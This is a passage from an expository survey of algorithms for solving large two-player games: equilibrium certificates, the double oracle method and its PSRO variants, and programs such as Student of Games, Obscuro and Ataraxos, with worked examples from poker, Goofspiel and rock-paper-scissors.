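In the example, the two versions are initially worth 0.5 and 0 to Ann. An optimistic Ann would choose the third move, so the algorithm explores it. Both versions are then worth 0, and the algorithm stops. Like URMAX, it assumes the best about anything it has not explored. If there is only one pair of optimistic strategies at each stage, the algorithm stops as soon as the pseudogame contains an exact certificate.

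### When small certificates exist

A certificate can leave out any position that the players reach only if both depart from their strategies. In a game like chess, alpha-beta search at its most efficient visits about the square root of the number of endings, and the positions it visits form an exact certificate.

Games in which each player chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice, also have small certificates. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that two-player games of this kind always have a near-equilibrium in which each player uses only a few strategies. Suppose each player has 1,000 strategies and uses 20. To check that neither player can gain much by switching, we need the payoffs of all 1,000 of each player's strategies against the other's 20, which is 39,600 of the million payoffs. An exact equilibrium can require many more. In rock-paper-scissors,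 the players must use all three moves, so the certificate needs all nine payoffs.

Zhang and Sandholm extended this result to longer games in which the players learn little as they go along. But they also found a game that has no small certificate. It consists of *T* rounds of matching pennies, each worth 1/*T*. After each round, Bob learns what Ann chose, but she does not learn what he chose. The number of endings, *N*, is 4 to the power of *T*, or about a million for ten rounds.

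In an exact equilibrium, Ann chooses at random in every round, because Bob could exploit any pattern. Bob therefore has some chance of reaching any ending by changing only his own choices. If a branch is unexplored, an optimistic Bob can assume he would win every remaining round there, so an exact certificate needs the whole tree. Accepting a small gap ε helps only a little, because the certificate still needs at least about *N* to the power of (1 − *k*ε) positions, where *k* is a constant.

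Even when a small certificate exists, it can be hard to find. Suppose Ann wins if she enters the right sequence of 40 zeros and ones, and otherwise Bob decides who wins. The certificate contains little more than the winning sequence, but an algorithm with no hints may have to try about a trillion sequences to find it. Zhang and Sandholm use games like this to prove that no algorithm can avoid taking time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate.

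Finding the *smallest* certificate is hard even with the whole tree available. It can be as hard as choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list, a problem with no known fast solution. In practice, any reasonably small certificate is enough.

### How small certificates are in practice

Zhang and Sandholm computed exact certificates for several small games, including Goofspiel and Leduc. In Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes with numbered cards, using each card only once. They see who won each prize but not what the other player bid. Leduc is a simplified form of poker. In this version, players can raise as often as they like, so the game tree is infinite.

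| Game | Positions | Share in the certificate found | Share after removing unnecessary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel with visible bids, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel with prizes in random order, 5 cards | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 with at most 12 raises in a row | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The share falls as the games grow. In ordinary Goofspiel, it fell from 27.5 per cent with four cards to 13.3 per cent with six. In Leduc, the algorithm never explored a position with more than 12 raises in a row, so it solved an infinite game with a finite certificate. These results are encouraging, but the games are tiny compared with chess or full-size poker, and even a tenth of a very large tree would be too much to explore.

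### When the only way to explore is to play

The 2020 method assumes the algorithm can jump to any position and look up the probability of every chance event. Many simulators, such as those for war games and financial markets, only let users play from the start. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) adapted the method to such simulators in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*.

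After each game, the algorithm adds the positions it visited to the pseudogame. It estimates the probabilities of chance events from how often it has seen each result, and widens the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error. For a single chance event that has two possible results and occurs in every game, the formula widens the bounds on each side by about 9 per cent of the range of possible payoffs after 1,000 games, and by about 5 per cent after 4,000. After *t* games, all the bounds, and therefore the certificate, are correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2/*t*².

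The guaranteed gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*, so halving it takes about four times as many games. Zhang and Sandholm proved that no method can do much better. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1/2, while another pays 1 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. A player needs many tries to tell which machine is better, whatever her method.

In tests on Goofspiel and Leduc, the algorithm found certificates after playing fewer games than there were positions in the tree. But a certificate counted as useful if it guaranteed a gap smaller than the whole range of payoffs, which is a low standard.

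### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Solving the pseudogame exactly after every few games can take too long, so Zhang and Sandholm also offer a version that improves the strategies gradually. This version can use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007 and poker programs have relied on since.

A player's *regret* for an action is how much more she would have earned by always choosing it than she did with the strategies she used. In *regret matching*, she chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, ignoring any with negative regret. Suppose Ann plays rock in her first game of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper. Paper would have earned her 1 more and scissors 2 more, so she next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

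In a longer game, a player keeps separate regret totals for each information set, a group of positions she cannot tell apart. She weights each regret by the probability that chance and her opponent would bring the game there if she tried to reach it. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the weight assumes she tries to get there, even if her strategy rarely does. In the card game, if Bob has been calling every bet, Ann loses $2 by bluffing and $1 by folding. Her regret for not folding grows, so she bluffs less. Bob's calls then do worse, so he calls less often.

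The players' latest strategies may keep changing in this way, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium. After *T* rounds, each player's average regret per round is at most a constant divided by √*T*, and exploitability falls at the same rate. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used an improved version of this method to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a form of two-player poker.

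### Growing the tree while improving the strategies

Counterfactual regret minimisation normally works through the whole tree, or samples from it, many times before the game begins. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, describe a program that instead builds a new tree whenever it has to move. Their method, *growing-tree counterfactual regret minimisation*, alternates between two phases:

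1. It updates the regrets and strategies on the current tree.
2. It simulates play from the current position, partly following its current strategy and partly exploring, and adds new positions where the simulation leaves the tree.

A neural network estimates values at the edge of the tree, using everything both players can observe and the probability of each hand or other secret that each player might have. So its estimates can change with the players' beliefs, as the value of Bob's position does.

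The program also has to avoid Bob's mistake of planning the rest of the game without considering how his opponent got there. Each new search therefore lets the opponent refuse to continue and take the payoff she expected under the previous search. In the card game, if Bob's previous strategy was the equilibrium one, Ann expected to lose $1 by betting with a queen and win $1.67 by betting with an ace. She would gain by continuing with a queen if he now planned to call less than two thirds of the time, and with an ace if he planned to call more often than that, so the new search has to keep his original strategy.

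Schmid and colleagues proved that the exploitability of the resulting play is at most

(5*D* + 2) × (*F*ε + *NU*√(*A*/*T*)).

Here *D* is the number of searches after the first, *F* is the largest number of estimated positions at the edge of the tree, and ε is the largest error in those estimates. *N* measures the size of the tree's interior, *U* is the largest difference in value between strategies, *A* is the largest number of actions available at once, and *T* is the number of rounds in each search. With perfect estimates, the bound falls to zero as *T* grows.

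This result is reassuring about the method, but it gives little information about any particular program. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the program searches ten more times after the first. If each search has 1,000 estimated positions with errors of up to 0.001, the bound is at least 52 × 1 = 52, even though no strategy in that game can have an exploitability above 2. In a large game, ε is also unknown. The researchers could calculate exploitability only in Leduc poker and on a small map of the board game Scotland Yard, where it fell with more training and more search.

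Student of Games was an early example of a single algorithm that could play games well both with and without hidden information. It beat Slumbot, the best openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em, by an average of 0.7 chips a hand, with the larger compulsory bet set at 100 chips. In Scotland Yard, where detectives hunt a fugitive they can rarely see, it won 55 per cent of games against the best existing program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search. It was also strong at chess and Go, but weaker than AlphaZero, which was designed for games without hidden information. In one Go match against AlphaZero, it won 2 of 400 games.

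### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Student of Games has to list every combination of private information the players might have, given what both can observe. This is feasible in two-player hold'em, which has about 1.6 million combinations of private cards. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can legally move to. They have so little common knowledge that the list can exceed 10¹⁸ positions, which is too many to enumerate.

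Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than any human. It differs from Student of Games in several ways:

- It lists only the positions consistent with its own observations, about 17,000 on average, and samples a few hundred of them to search.
- It keeps positions that, as far as it knows, its opponent might think possible. It drops those that matter only through longer chains of reasoning about what each player knows the other knows.
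- Only one player explores at a time in its simulations, while the other follows the current strategy. As with certificates, positions that neither player's strategy leads to cannot affect the equilibrium.
- The ordinary chess program Stockfish evaluates new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
- It randomises among at most three moves, and only when its calculations suggest that this is safe. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability.

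Some randomness is essential. If a player followed a fixed strategy that her opponent knew, he could work out where her pieces were and would in effect be playing ordinary chess.

| Obscuro's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous best program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| The top-ranked human player | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The second row leaves out 17 games, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who lost on purpose. Obscuro played the human matches on an ordinary desktop computer.

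Zhang and Sandholm also tested what each feature contributed. The full program scored 70.2 per cent against a version that could randomise freely, but only 53.3 per cent against one in which both players explored at once. Limiting randomness therefore helped much more, even though it meant departing from the strategy the program had calculated. Stockfish's evaluations helped even more, as the full program scored 81.9 per cent against a version that only counted material and visible squares.

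Obscuro can list every position it considers possible, but this would not work in games with far more hidden information, such as Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos uses a neural network to guess the hidden pieces and searches only plausible arrangements. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), it beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws.

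### Strong play without a proven bound

Obscuro's strategies come with no certificate. They were typically within about half a pawn of equilibrium, but Zhang and Sandholm could measure this only in the tree Obscuro had built, using Stockfish's estimates for the positions where the tree stopped. A certificate would need bounds in place of those estimates. For most unfinished positions, the only certain bounds are a loss and a win, so the guaranteed limit on the distance from equilibrium would probably be close to the full range of payoffs.

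Obscuro's search could also make its play worse, because the positions it drops may matter. Its predecessor's search has the same weakness. Zhang and Sandholm, who introduced that earlier search in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, found a game in which it produces a worse strategy than the one it started from.

More matches would not settle whether a strategy is good. Even a perfect player sometimes loses to a beginner at Fog of War chess, because good play involves taking risks. Obscuro occasionally loses within two moves by leaving its king open to an attack it cannot see, and this may be part of an equilibrium strategy. A win is also weak evidence, since the opponent may not have found the best reply. Schmid and colleagues tested their poker program against an opponent designed to exploit it. The opponent lost heavily, but it could only fold or call. Such a test can prove that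 a strategy is exploitable but cannot rule it out.

Proofs about Fog of War chess so far cover only endgames with very few pieces. *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* (Gehnen and Stannat, 2026) proves that a king and queen can always beat a lone king if the stronger side knows where that king starts. A king and two rooks can always force a win, but a king and one rook cannot, although they can in ordinary chess.

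## Solving games by adding strategies one at a time

A certificate makes a large game manageable by leaving out parts of the game tree. Another approach leaves out strategies. In a *restricted game*, the players may use only the complete strategies found so far, and a program keeps adding new ones.

### The double oracle method

In 2003, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, proposed the *double oracle* method for two-player zero-sum games. An *oracle* here is a procedure that finds a player's best reply to a given strategy. The method uses one for each player:

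1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, search all the strategies in the full game for the best reply to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
4. If neither reply does better than the player's current strategy, stop. Otherwise, add the replies to the restricted game and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the method takes three rounds.

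| Round | Available moves | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best reply in the full game | Gain from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each move one third of the time | None is better | 0 |

The method stops only after comparing each player's strategy with every alternative in the full game and finding no improvement, so the strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Solving the restricted game alone doesn't establish this, since playing paper is an equilibrium of the restricted game in round 2 but not of the full game.

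The method eventually stops if the number of strategies is finite. A reply that improves on a restricted equilibrium cannot already be in the restricted game, so every round before the last adds at least one new strategy.

If the program stops early, we can also use the best replies to bound how far the players' current strategies are from equilibrium. Suppose Ann's current strategy earns 0.2 against Bob's best reply, and her best reply to Bob's current strategy earns 0.3. Her equilibrium payoff is then between 0.2 and 0.3, so the exploitability of each current strategy is at most 0.1.

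### How many strategies the method needs

Solving rock-paper-scissors takes all three moves because its only equilibrium uses all of them, but many games can be solved with only a small share of their strategies. McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a robot has to cross a room while an opponent hides sensors to watch it. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, the method finished in 47 rounds, so it used fewer than 50 of the placements. It took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104 seconds for solving the whole game at once.

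But the method can be extremely slow even when the equilibrium is simple. Zhang and Sandholm's *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 0 up to some limit. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players choose the highest number.

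If both start with 0, the best reply is 1. The best reply to 1 is 2, and so on, so the method adds every number in turn. If the players enter their numbers as 40 binary digits, this takes about 1.1 trillion rounds, although the rules are very short. The players' strategies do not become safer along the way, because until the method adds the highest number, each new choice loses 2 points, the worst possible result, to the next number up.

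Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the method usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong play, even in very large games. Nobody has a good general account of which games are easy for it.

### Learning the best reply

Step 3 of the method searches the full set of strategies. This is easier than solving the game because the opponent's strategy is fixed, so only one player has a decision to make. The robot's oracle was a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path across a map, but it still took at least 90 per cent of the running time. In a large game with hidden information, an exact search is usually impossible.

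Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its play by trial and error. In each round, their method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), trains a neural network against opponents drawn from the current mix of strategies, then adds the trained network to the restricted game. It estimates the payoffs between strategies by simulating games. Researchers have used versions of PSRO for StarCraft and a smaller form of Stratego.

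The change weakens the guarantee. If training always finds a reply within ε of the best one, PSRO can stop only when neither player could gain more than ε by deviating, apart from errors in the estimated payoffs. But in a large game nobody knows ε. If training fails to find scissors in round 2 of the example above, PSRO stops with both players choosing paper, which always loses to scissors.

Training also takes many runs, because each player needs a separate one in every round. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) train all the players' replies on records of the same games. But players using their current strategies produce few records of the moves those strategies avoid, and a better reply may depend on such moves. In Leduc poker, the simplest version of the method stopped improving much earlier than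 ordinary PSRO did.

The best version had players follow their partly trained replies half the time while collecting records. It came close to PSRO's accuracy with 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Bighashdel and colleagues also prove that if players explore with probability δ and find replies within ε of the best, the method ends within ε + 2*R*δ of equilibrium, where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The best version used a δ of 0.5, which makes 2*R*δ equal to *R*. No player could gain more than *R* by deviating, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting.

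### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

Programs often run out of time before they finish solving a large game, so the quality of their intermediate solutions matters. Adding a strategy can make these solutions worse. The following game, which has three strategies, reproduces the figures in an example from *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The second strategy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw.

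| Strategy | Best reply | Loss to the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 1 |
| Second | Third | 2 |
| First two thirds of the time, otherwise second | Second or third | 2/3 |

If both players start with the first strategy, the double oracle method adds the second, which beats the first. The new restricted equilibrium therefore uses only the second strategy, and exploitability rises from 1 to 2. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), there is no limit to how much exploitability can rise before the method finishes.

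McAleer and colleagues solve this by choosing the mix of available strategies that loses least against the strongest reply in the full game, as in the last row of the table. Exploitability then never rises, because a player who gains a new strategy can still use her old mix. But the program now has to search the full game for replies when it chooses the mix, as well as when it looks for a strategy to add. For large games they again use reinforcement learning, which gives no such guarantee, though exploitability tended not to rise in their tests.

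### Choosing which strategies to add

A best reply may beat the current strategies without doing much to improve the set as a whole. Global PSRO, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, therefore compares several candidates in each round:

1. It trains replies to several different mixes of the current strategies.
2. For each reply, it estimates how exploitable the safest mix would be if that reply joined the set.
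3. It adds the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the best opposing strategy it found while making that estimate.

In Goofspiel with 13 cards, the safest mix of strategies from Global PSRO had an estimated exploitability of 0.046 after 153.6 million simulated steps. Ordinary PSRO reached 0.193 in the same number of steps, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers had to estimate them with trained opponents, which may have missed the best reply. In tests on smaller games, performance fell most when the program considered only one candidate or chose among them at random.

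Zhang and colleagues also prove that for every rule that chooses a mix using only the payoffs between current strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Global PSRO can avoid some of these failures because it tests candidates against opponents from outside the current set.

Global PSRO would not help much in the bigger-number game, however. The best reply to any mix of numbers up to 50 is at most 51, so comparing candidates cannot reveal that a much higher number would be better. With 40 binary digits, Global PSRO would still need more than half a trillion rounds, because it adds two strategies per round.

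### Combining old and new strategies

Instead of solving each restricted game exactly, a program can play many rounds and gradually give more weight to strategies that do well. It then needs a starting weight for each new strategy. An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, makes all the weights equal again whenever it adds a strategy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. This is quick to calculate because a strategy's total payoff over all past rounds is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

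Suppose two strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and a new strategy would have earned a weight of 3. Virtual Double Oracle uses the three strategies 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. A reset would use each 1/3 of the time, losing the information that the first had done better than the second.

After *T* rounds, with *k* strategies found, the exploitability of Virtual Double Oracle is at most a constant times √(*k*/*T*), provided that new strategies do not get too large a share of the play when they are added. The bound for Online Double Oracle is larger by a factor of √(ln *k*). But the bound for Virtual Double Oracle counts only replies that are already in the restricted game. Wang and colleagues call the rest of the exploitability the *discovery gap*. In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, exploitability within the restricted game is zero, but the discovery gap is 1 for each player because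 scissors is not yet in the restricted game.

In Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, Virtual Double Oracle found the strategies it needed after about 20 searches for a best reply, compared with about 55 for the method that resets the weights. When the researchers deliberately made the replies less accurate, Virtual Double Oracle became more exploitable than the resetting method in two larger games. Giving past results less influence solved this problem, but the researchers chose how much less after seeing the outcome of the experiments.

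### Strategies written by language models

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, use a language model as the oracle. It receives the rules of the game, along with the code of the current opponents or a description of how they play, and writes a program that should beat them. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and compared three versions:

- The model gets a single attempt in each round.
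- It can revise a losing program up to ten times.
- It works within AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps many versions of a program and repeatedly asks the model to modify the better ones.

The researchers tested the resulting strategies in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, mostly from past competitions, and in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against three opponents. One poker opponent played close to equilibrium, one always called, and one folded whenever it could. The table shows net winnings per match for versions that received descriptions of their opponents.

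| Oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Poker, average | Poker, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Language model with revisions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the versions that searched harder for replies had smaller worst-case losses but won less on average. PSRO looks for strategies that are hard to beat, and these are not always the best at exploiting weak opponents. In poker, searching harder improved both worst-case losses and average winnings.

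People can also read these strategies, which is difficult with a neural network. The most successful rock-paper-scissors program combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw. It also tried to predict what the opponent expected it to do.

The worst losses in the table cover only a fixed list of opponents, so the programs' exploitability could be much higher. The language model's training data probably also included discussions of rock-paper-scissors strategies, so its success there is weaker evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar game.

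### A hidden set of better strategies

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games with a huge number of strategies, of which a small, unknown set always does better than the rest. The motivating example is debate between AI systems, where most possible strings of words are not sensible arguments. In the paper's model, a strategy in the hidden set gives a reward between 1 and 1 + ρ whatever the opponent does, and any other strategy gives a reward between 0 and ρ, where ρ is less than 1.

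Their algorithm resembles the double oracle method. It keeps a growing set of strategies and adds best replies to the opponent's past play. These replies always belong to the hidden set, because strategies in that set earn at least 1 per round and all others earn less. The player therefore does not have to try the inferior strategies one at a time.

The main guarantee limits *swap regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by consistently replacing some of her strategies with others, such as using B every time she used A. If the hidden set has *r* strategies, her average swap regret after *T* rounds is at most a constant times √(*r*³ ln *r* / *T*). This bound does not depend on the total number of strategies. With 10 hidden strategies and a million rounds, it is about 0.05 times the constant. For a game with a million strategies in all and the same number of rounds, an older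 bound is about 3.7 times its own constant, which is too large to be useful.

If every player's average swap regret approaches zero, play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player can get a suggested strategy from a shared signal, and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. Even if the game has no hidden set, the algorithm ensures that a player eventually does almost as well on average as she would have with the best single strategy.

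The published algorithm looks for new strategies only in the first log *T* rounds, fewer than 25 out of a million, but the proof about swap regret needs the search to continue. If the search stops, an opponent could later change how she plays, and the player might never add the hidden strategy that has become best. Continuing the search should fix this.

A more important limitation is that the algorithm needs an oracle that can already search every strategy. The oracle adds a random bonus to each strategy's past score and returns the strategy with the highest total. Buzaglo and colleagues count each search as a single step, however many strategies there are. They show how to learn quickly with such an oracle, but not how to build one. They also acknowledge that many games may not have a set of strategies that is better whatever the opponent does. Rock-paper-scissors has no such set, because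 every move loses to another.

### When no better reply turns up

A program can check that a new strategy beats the current ones by playing them against each other. Proving that no better strategy exists is harder. If an oracle searches every strategy and finds no improvement, that proves there is none, but when the oracle is a learning algorithm or a language model, its failure to find one is only evidence. That evidence is stronger the more likely the oracle was to find an improvement if one existed.

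Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a better reply exists, and that each training run would find it 80 per cent of the time. After three independent failures, she should put the chance that it exists at about 0.8 per cent. If she also thinks that one in ten better replies is of a kind her training method can never find, the chance after three failures is still nearly 10 per cent, and further failures can never reduce it below 9 per cent. Trying a different search method might then tell her more than another thousand runs of the same one.

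McMahan and colleagues did not have this problem with their robot, because their path-finding algorithm always finds the best path on the map. But it searches only the paths that their map allows, and the map treats overturned tables as obstacles. If the robot could climb over the tables, there might be a better path that the algorithm could not find.
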